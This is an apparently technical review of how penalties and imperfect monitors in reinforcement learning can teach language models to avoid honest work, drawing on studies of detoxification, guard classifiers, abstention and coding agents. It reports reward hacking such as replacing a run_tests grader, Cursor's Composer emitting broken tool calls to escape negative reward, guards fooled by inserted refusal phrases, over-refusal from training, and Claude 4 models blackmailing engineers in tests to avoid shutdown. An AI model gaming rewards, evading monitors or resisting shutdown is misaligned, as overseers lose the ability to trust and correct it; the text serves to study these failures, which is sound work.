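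$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The factor $w_i$ appears because a policy that the model rarely uses gets little feedback, which gives common policies a head start. For example, suppose the model begins with 50% of its weight on its current behaviour, 45% on writing no test code, and 5% on leaving the grader alone. With a one-point penalty, these policies lose an average of 0.1, 0.0056 and 0 points per rollout, respectively. The score for writing no test code initially rises about eight times as fast as the score for leaving the grader alone, even though writing no test code loses slightly more points.

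Barzdukas and colleagues prove that only the policies with the highest reward survive in the long run. But once the current behaviour has gone, the rewards of the right and wrong policies differ by only 0.0056 points, so the right one may not overtake the wrong one before training ends. If two policies earn exactly the same reward, the one that started with more weight keeps increasing its lead.

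To test whether a real model would behave like this, researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. On identical questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero because the model now nearly always answered as Alice.

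Nothing in the reinforcement learning discouraged answers to B questions. The model refused them because training favored the character that did best on A questions, and that character also refused B questions. The same pattern appeared with three other models, and when the two characters differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. These results show that reinforcement learning can select a habit of refusal that it never rewards directly. But the experimenters had deliberately tied each character to a label, so the results don't show how often a model would have such a habit without being given one.

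The associations most relevant to penalties are those with wrongdoing. In one of Murray and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for a PHP function and warned that it was dangerous and likely illegal. The request mentioned invoices and vouchers, and they attribute the refusal to this financial vocabulary, although they cannot observe what triggered it. If a model already associates payment code with wrongdoing, a penalty for an exploit in payment code might more easily teach it to avoid the whole subject. A direct test of this conjecture would pair the same exploit with features that the model associates with wrongdoing to different degrees, then compare how much the model later avoids each feature.

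### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Researchers working on game-playing agents call a closely related failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known case. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies to a coin, which is the only source of reward. The coin was always at the far right during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran competently to the end of the level without collecting it.

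Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made this less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Moving the coin separates it from the wall, much as honest tests separate test code from cheating. In CoinRun, the designers control where the coin is, but the policy's own behaviour determines how many honest tests appear in the 1,000 rollouts.

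*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes a more recent approach, training a policy to minimize its largest *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the score the policy gets there. Training for average reward can tolerate a wrong goal if the situations that expose it are rare. Minimizing the largest regret rules that out in theory, because a rare environment counts as much as a common one. In the example, a policy that avoids test code loses little reward on average but does badly on every task that requires tests. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random environments, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. Such methods also need training environments in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

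Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of training order. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal object, and the rest were trained on one object and then another. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents chose fairly consistently, and a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did.

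The agents kept preferences from the first training stage after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than if the goals had nothing in common. So an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would mostly keep looking for crosses and develop little preference for black. Reversing the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

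A model that first learned to avoid test code might likewise learn less from later training aimed at the exploit itself. But Brown and Young's agents learned what to seek rather than what to avoid, and they were small networks trained only on mazes. The experiment therefore supports the general point that training order matters better than it supports any prediction about a coding model.

### Spread beyond the trained condition

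If a model avoids test code only in the environment where it was penalized, the habit does little harm. OpenAI's investigation of creature words measured a habit both inside and outside the condition that produced it. Its figures imply that the Nerdy personality used "goblin" about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

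The rise can be similar despite the large gap in use because it is proportional. A word that is rare outside the Nerdy personality can double in frequency and still be rare. If a penalty spread in the same way, a model that halved its use of test code in the penalized environment would also roughly halve it elsewhere. Where tests had been common, users would get many fewer of them.

GPT-5.5 also used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. Investigators also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among its verbal tics. Fine-tuning data can include earlier models' outputs, so the increase between releases does not show how much of the habit spread through reinforcement learning alone. The comparison with and without the prompt during training is better evidence of that.

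These measurements all concern a reward, and the effect of a penalty may not spread as far. Rewarding a word makes it appear in more rollouts, where it can be rewarded again, while a penalized feature becomes rarer and so is penalized less often. Later models trained on the model's outputs could still learn to leave tests out of programs, but OpenAI didn't measure anything like this. That habit would also be harder to notice than the goblins, which users and employees complained about, because someone who gets a working program without tests may see nothing wrong with it.

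### When the lesson is too narrow

A model can also learn to behave well only when a surface feature is present. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had learned to exploit their rewards and had also become misaligned more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work, reporting that subsequent safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests but not on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. On some of those tasks, up to 70% of the earlier effect remained. Because the safety training used chat-like prompts, a model could satisfy it by learning to behave well only in chats. Unlike in the test-code case, the model avoided too little rather than too much.

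Dubiński and colleagues started from the finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning its users also begins to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In their own experiments, they used supervised training on GPT-4o with various mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The harmless examples had mostly confined the behaviour to prompts that looked like coding tasks.

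The effect was much weaker when the harmless chat came after the insecure code. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, all of them on two of the eight questions. This barely supports the idea that later training leaves a hidden problem. The results from mixed data are much stronger, but neither experiment involved a penalty or reinforcement learning.

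Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional agentic tests to avoid being shut down, and attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. To test the effect of variety, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were of no use for the requests, but including these environments made behaviour on the agentic tests improve faster. The gain was small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts because both changed together.

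However, what a model learns from chat data can carry over to other settings. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations involved no tools, but they improved behaviour on the agentic tests as much as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

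Explanations in the training data seem to have accounted for much of the improvement. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on transcripts that resembled the agentic tests and showed it behaving well, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With similar transcripts in which the model discussed its ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. One plausible reading is that stated reasons rule out some of the surface rules that would otherwise fit the examples. A penalty gives no reasons, so the model has to infer the rule from which rollouts lost reward.

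## When the detector itself penalizes the surface feature

In the examples so far, the monitor flagged only exploits. If it also flags honest tests, a policy that stops writing test code has learned correctly from its penalties and reproduced the monitor's error.

Developers collect labelled examples of cheating and honest programs, and most of the cheating ones contain test code. A detector trained on these examples learns the shortcut of treating test code as a sign of cheating. During reinforcement learning, it flags some honest tests along with the fake ones. Programs with honest tests then receive less reward on average than programs without tests, so the policy writes fewer honest tests.

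A faulty monitor, unlike an accurate one, keeps penalizing test code after the policy has stopped cheating. Suppose it flags 20% of programs with honest tests and none without tests, and each flag subtracts one point. Even a policy that never cheats then loses an average of 0.2 points per program with tests. Larger batches and finer credit assignment don't help, because the average reward itself is now higher when the policy leaves tests out.

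Many training runs limit how far the policy can move by charging it $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much its output probabilities have changed. If honest programs with and without tests otherwise earn the same, and the starting policy writes tests with probability $p_0$, the best policy under this charge writes them with probability $p$, where

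$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-f/\beta}$$

and $f$ is the false-alarm rate on honest tests. With $f = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the share of programs with tests falls from 50% to 12%. This assumes that every honest test is equally likely to set off a false alarm. If the monitor always flags the same recognizable fifth of honest tests, the policy drops that fifth and keeps the rest, and the share falls only to 44%.

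### Detoxified language models

The best early measurements come from attempts to stop language models from producing insults, slurs and other toxic text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model. All four relied on online comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic.

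Only domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) retrains the model, by continuing ordinary training on the nontoxic comments. The other three methods intervene while the model generates text. PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activity and uses it to nudge that activity at each step. GeDi combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller, separately trained model. Filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

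These three methods don't train the model, so the detector's errors affect only the output, and switching the method off restores the original behaviour. DAPT is closer to surface avoidance because it does change the model, but it applies no penalty. Its nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is leaving flagged rollouts out of the update.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Higher perplexity means worse prediction. They tested nontoxic tweets in African-American English, equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English, and 1,000 nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose on all three sets, but it rose more on the African-American English tweets and those with identity terms. Under PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English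 and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. (GeDi's default setting was stronger still and made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a much weaker one.)

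Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a kind of text, but doesn't directly measure whether the model avoids writing it. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse for African-American English prompts in topic, fluency and style, with the largest drop in staying on topic. When judging topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-Aligned English prompts.

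The proposed cause is the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English misjudge it as toxic, and much abuse targets minorities, so words for those groups often appear in toxic comments. Earlier research supports both points, but Xu and colleagues did not correct the labels and repeat the experiment. They acknowledge that some of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from training on comments and testing on tweets.

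### What filtering removes from the training data

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested retraining more thoroughly. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text, after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents, and the model trained on them predicted web text about as poorly as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

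The classifier scored 27.9% of a sample of African-American English tweets above 0.5, where 1 is the most toxic, compared with 15.4% of White-Aligned English tweets. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the African-American English tweets, and the filtered models lost more of their ability to predict those tweets than the White-Aligned English ones.

Filtering also worsened the model's coverage of some topics, and not only those where it was already weak. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses (the logarithm of perplexity) of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model had also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering worsened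 its predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans.

These comparisons can miss severe avoidance. Suppose a filter accepts each text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$ and draws again after a rejection. An accepted text of $n$ tokens then keeps at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of its original probability, so

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small change in loss does not show that bias is small. The same applies to test code, so developers would do better to count how often the model writes tests than to measure how well it predicts them.

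As filtering grew stronger, a larger share of the classifier's remaining flags were false. Human annotators disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that Perspective gave to outputs from the strongly detoxified models. Outputs that mentioned the word "gay" made up 4.1% of those flagged from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those flagged from the most heavily filtered one. However, one of the researchers read 50 such outputs and found that 34% seemed toxic, 32% seemed harmless and the rest were unclear.

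As a penalty makes exploits rarer, a larger share of the penalties could fall on honest programs. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest programs. When a quarter of all programs cheat, 94% of its flags are correct. When only 1% cheat, 32% are correct, so the policy is penalized mostly for honest work.

### Newer detectors

Both studies used small models that predate most reinforcement learning on language models, and neither trained a policy on a detector's verdicts. Researchers have audited newer detectors, but no one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026.

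For dialect, the closest recent work is on reward models, which score answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used hand-written rules to translate a standard set of prompts and answers into African American Language, then scored both versions with 17 reward models. After translation, every model chose the preferred answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also scored a mainstream English reply above a dialect reply when the prompt was in dialect.

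A policy trained with these reward models might therefore learn to avoid the dialect, but Mire and colleagues did not train one. The reward models may also have given the translations lower scores for being unnatural rather than for the dialect itself. Speakers of the dialect had rated one set of the translation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, nine reward models favoured the dialect version and six favoured the mainstream one. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score.

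*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined *guards*, classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Both guards also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

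These rates come only from web sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text. The sentences about different groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how many were pornographic. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, but the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. The audit is good evidence that current guards make errors people would not, but weaker evidence that the identity terms cause those errors.

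### Refusal wording as a shortcut

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) isolated a feature more cleanly by changing it while keeping the harmful content fixed. They inserted a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", into responses that humans had labeled harmful. They then counted how often at least one of three such phrases changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they inserted unrelated sentences, such as one naming the capital of France.

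They traced the shortcut to how developers build training data. Most of the harmless responses to harmful prompts come from models with safety training, which usually refuse, while the harmful responses come from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a common dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining a danger or offering other help.

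| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of 282 harmful responses with the phrase at the start. Four guards with undisclosed training data fell between 6.0% and 18.1%. The effect also appeared when the phrase came in the middle or at the end. Smaller guards were generally more susceptible than larger ones of the same family. For WildGuard, "I cannot" alone changed 4.6% of verdicts and the full sentence changed 21.4%, while "fulfill your request" changed none. The guard was therefore responding to the expressed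 refusal, not just to the extra words.

The ranking fits the unbalanced-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain the same guard on balanced data.

The researchers also showed that developers can weaken the shortcut without retraining the guard. They froze a guard's weights and learned an on-off switch for each attention head and neuron. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and those switched off had to account for the shortcut. Permanently disabling the switched-off components, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, cut the average rate of changed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unmodified responses barely changed, and the guards still recognized genuine refusals. The fix also worked for phrases in positions it had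 not been trained on, though GuardReasoner-1B still changed its verdict on 11.7% of responses.

This shortcut makes guards miss harmful content. Feng and colleagues did not find that it makes them flag harmless text, so its most direct effect on a policy would be to reward refusal phrases, even when they precede harmful content. The policy could also learn to avoid direct answers if the guard wrongly flagged some of them, since refusing would then be the safer way to earn reward.

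### Training a policy on a guard's verdicts

Feng and colleagues did not train a policy, and it appears that no one has trained one in a way that isolates the effect of this shortcut. The nearest result is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. Feng and colleagues tested the smaller and larger versions of the guard. All the training prompts were harmful. Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1 if the guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise.

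The model's refusal rate without its reasoning mode rose from 12.9% of test prompts to 96.6%. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If this rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. A second reward added a score for helpfulness and penalized refusals. Under this reward, the model refused 5.3% of prompts, while an independent guard's safety rating rose from 64.7% to 98.1%.

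In the experiment, a policy trained only on a guard's approval ended up refusing almost everything. An accurate guard could have led to the same result, because a plain refusal really is safe and the first reward did not include helpfulness. The model doesn't seem to have learned to put refusal phrases in front of harmful content, since a separate language-model judge rated 99.7% of its responses safe. Training one policy on an ordinary guard and another on the same guard with its shortcut disabled would show how much the shortcut contributes to the refusals.

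### How far better detectors would help

This route is an argument for better detectors. A monitor that never flags an honest test gives the policy no incentive to avoid honest tests, and the Aegis2 results suggest that more varied training data can help.

Improving a detector also depends on how well its training generalizes. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning on labelled examples made a guard model flag harmless inputs more often. When the harmless examples in a later stage of reinforcement learning resembled those from the fine-tuning, the guard earned nearly perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless inputs in testing. The language-model judges used as monitors in some coding experiments could make similar errors.

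Even with a perfect detector, a penalty can teach the wrong thing in the other ways. The monitor made no mistakes in the examples with 16 programs and 1,000 rollouts, but the penalty could still suppress honest tests in both. An accurate detector also doesn't ensure that an honest attempt earns more than declining the task. A penalty based on the error-free file comparison in *Countdown-Code* could still teach a policy to avoid editing files if the policy had rarely edited one honestly.

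## When avoiding the task pays better than attempting it

A policy can avoid a kind of task because avoiding it earns more reward than attempting it, even when the policy has learned the reward correctly. For example, one algorithm paused Tetris so that it never lost.

Suppose the policy in the constructed case can reply that it can't solve a problem, and that this reply earns 0. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1, while an honest failure earns 0. The monitor wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, whether or not they succeed, and a flagged attempt earns $-P$ instead. On average, an attempt then earns

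$$(1-f)\,p - fP$$

Declining wins when this is below zero, which happens when

$$f > \frac{p}{p+P}$$

If the policy solves 30% of a given kind of problem, the threshold is a false-flag rate of 23% at $P=1$ and 9% at $P=3$. The threshold also depends on which attempts the monitor flags. At $P=1$, it would be 15% if the monitor flagged only successes, as it might if it treated unexpected passes as suspicious, and 30% if it flagged only failures.

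We can also turn the condition around and ask how often the policy has to succeed for an attempt to be worthwhile. The answer is $fP/(1-f)$:

| Honest attempts wrongly flagged | Success rate needed at P = 1 | At P = 3 | At P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 53% |
| 10% | 11% | 33% | Declining always wins |
| 20% | 25% | 75% | Declining always wins |

The policy abandons hard tasks first because the reward from its successes has to offset the penalties from false flags, and it rarely succeeds on hard tasks. A larger penalty proportionally raises the success rate needed to make an attempt worthwhile, so it also affects tasks that the policy often solves.

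The model has this incentive only if a flagged attempt earns less reward than declining. If a flagged attempt, a wrong answer and declining all earn the same reward, as they could at the largest penalty in *Countdown-Code*, then $P=0$ and declining never earns more than an honest attempt.

An accurate monitor doesn't fully remove the problem, because the policy may still use exploits in some of its attempts. In that case, $f$ in the formula is the rate of real exploits. If that rate is 0.25, with $p=0.3$ and $P=1$, the policy's attempts earn an average of −0.025, less than it would get by declining. Attempts without exploits would earn an average of 0.3, but the policy has to learn to make them before it learns to decline.

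### Penalties for wrong answers

The best measurements of this incentive come from training models to say "I don't know". The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty $\lambda$ while training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, two thirds of them easy and one third hard. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong. At $\lambda=10$, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. At $\lambda=20$, the model abstained on everything.

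Training at $\lambda=20$ missed a better policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained at $\lambda=10$ with a penalty of 20, it still earned 0.559 per puzzle, compared with zero for abstaining on everything.

When Qwen3.5-4B was trained on competition mathematics, raising the wrong-answer penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to about 34%. These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. The stricter model earns far more reward under a penalty of 10, but it is less useful to someone who can easily check an answer.

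### Cursor's coding model

A deployed model seems to have found similar ways to avoid risk. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

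Discarding an example can act as a reward because training compares each reward with a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, 0.5, and the model succeeds on 20% of one kind of task. A valid attempt at that kind of task then has an average advantage of −0.3, while a discarded one has no effect. Computing a separate baseline for each prompt would largely remove this difference, but a live request normally gets only one response, so there are no others to compare it with.

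In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question worse than editing, however many Composer had already asked, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, but did not say what it changed.

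Cursor's own account includes a chart of the editing rate but no controlled comparison in which only the reward rule differs. Cursor was also penalizing poor work, not an exploit, so neither case shows what happens after a penalty for an exploit.

Other projects support part of the explanation. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training a model to reason with tools, found that discarding outputs that exceeded the length limit made such outputs more common. When the developers kept them and gave them a negative reward, any spike in their frequency quickly subsided. In *EasyPPO* (2026), excluding overlong outputs from training raised the reward of completed outputs, while the share of outputs that were cut off approached 100%. Neither result shows that the model exceeded the limit specifically on tasks it was likely to fail.

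Broken tool calls can also become more common even when no one discards them. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that small models such as Qwen3-4B began making many of them after about 40 training steps, in a system that returned an error message and let the model continue. Knowing how much more often Composer made broken calls on hard tasks than on easy ones would help determine whether avoidance caused them.

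*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) also uses the practice that Cursor abandoned. It excludes the final reward of rollouts with format errors from training, on the grounds that such errors are weak evidence of the quality of the model's reasoning. Developers who exclude flagged exploits from the update, instead of penalizing them, could create the same problem. On a task the policy usually fails, an honest failure might then be penalized more than a flagged exploit.

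Sometimes developers want a model to hold back. Cursor also used reinforcement learning to train Tab, which suggests code as the user types. The new version makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, users accept about as many suggestions as before and have fewer bad ones to dismiss. Composer's questions were different because users had asked for the edits.

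### Silence on questions the model can answer

In the simplest account, a policy attempts a task only when its chance of success exceeds the threshold. Actual training can make a model abstain far more broadly than this. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems and allowed it to answer "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of $0.701/0.299 = 2.34$. They trained for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

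| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | About 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

In the run at 2.93, the model kept answering because it improved. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed the required 75%. In this run, the model did abstain more often on harder problems: it abstained on 11% of the held-out problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight tries, but on only 1% of the others.

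At the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight tries, which was almost certainly the wrong choice under the reward. The required accuracy of 90% was higher than the model's average accuracy, and the model seems to have based its decision on that average instead of judging each problem separately.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found the cause of this spread. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions that it usually got right, mixed with enough harder ones that answering everything would lose points. The model had to choose between answering and refusing in the first token of each response, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly from the model.

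On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it still had the knowledge it had stopped using.

For comparison, they repeated each run without the reward signal from the harder questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000. Penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering questions it could answer. The reward favoured abstaining on the hard questions, but the model wrongly generalized this to the easy ones. Both can easily occur in a real training run, and better rewards for easy tasks would not be enough to prevent the wrong generalization.

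Che and colleagues also explain why the model doesn't quickly recover. Write $a$ for the probability of answering a question, $v$ for its log-odds and $v_0$ for its log-odds before training. If $m$ is the average reward for answering and $\beta$ is the strength of the charge for moving away from the starting model, the push on $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\left[m-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.008 when it answers only 0.8% of the time. It shrinks the reward for answering and the pull back towards the starting model by the same proportion. The average reward still rises towards zero, because a model that rarely answers makes fewer mistakes, so the training curve looks like progress.

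A model that stops answering can start again. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered to a median of 1.0. Both models came from the same family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. They did not test free-text refusals, which have no fixed first token.

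In a less artificial comparison, reported in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions. When trained with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model answered 56.3% of test questions correctly and never abstained. When trained with a one-point deduction for wrong answers, it answered 34.9% correctly, below the untrained model's 38.7%, and abstained on 53.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since with the deduction, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. But Gao and colleagues also found that, early in training, most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO always favours abstaining, even if the model could have learned the answer later.

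Penalizing unnecessary abstention reduces it. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions refused many of them. Adding a penalty restored much of its accuracy, and a penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5. Cursor applies the same logic to broken tool calls.

### How far this applies to penalized exploits

None of these experiments penalized an exploit. A penalty for wrong answers charges every failed attempt, whereas a penalty for exploits charges honest work only through false flags. The two require the same success rate when

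$$\frac{fP}{1-f} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Bottman and Oblomkov's model stopped answering when the chance of success needed to justify an attempt reached 90%. To raise the requirement that high, a monitor would have to flag about 23% of honest attempts at a penalty of $P=3$, or 8% at $P=10$. Moderate penalties and a good monitor should therefore create much weaker pressure to avoid tasks than in the most dramatic abstention results. Developers add to that pressure if they also subtract points for failed tests.

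GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the calculation again. If only one rollout in a group of $G$ attempts the task and the rest decline, any nonzero reward gives that attempt an advantage of $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$. As Che and colleagues point out, the reward affects only the sign of this advantage. Once attempts are rare, a penalty of 3 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for $p=0.3$ rises from 9% to 23%. A penalty below 1 also acts like a penalty of 1, which makes it harsher.

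Training can also reinforce declining only if the policy already declines occasionally. Gao and colleagues first trained one model with a reward that eliminated abstention, then switched to a reward that favoured it on questions the model could not answer. The model still never abstained, because its rollouts contained no abstentions to reward. For the same reason, a coding model that always attempts the task might not learn to avoid it, unless it produces something else that works as a refusal, such as a broken tool call.

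## Experiments that penalize exploits during training

Few published experiments penalize an exploit during training and then measure how well the model still does honest work. The closest to the constructed case is *Steering RL Training*, the late-2025 benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda that introduced the `run_tests` loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A correct program earned 3 points, and a program in the requested format earned another 0.5. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that it could replace the function.

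Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its answers. With no countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run. After training, 79% of its answers to new problems were exploits, meaning the program failed the real tests and passed only the model's own version. Another 14% replaced the function but also solved the problem.

When a monitor flagged a program, the researchers either subtracted 3 points, which cancels the reward for correctness (penalty), or left the program out of the update (screening). They combined each response with several monitors and ran each combination three times. In the table, the exact monitor uses the full set of real tests, and the judge is Claude Haiku 4.5.

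| Monitor | Runs in which exploits took over, with a penalty | Runs in which exploits took over, with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

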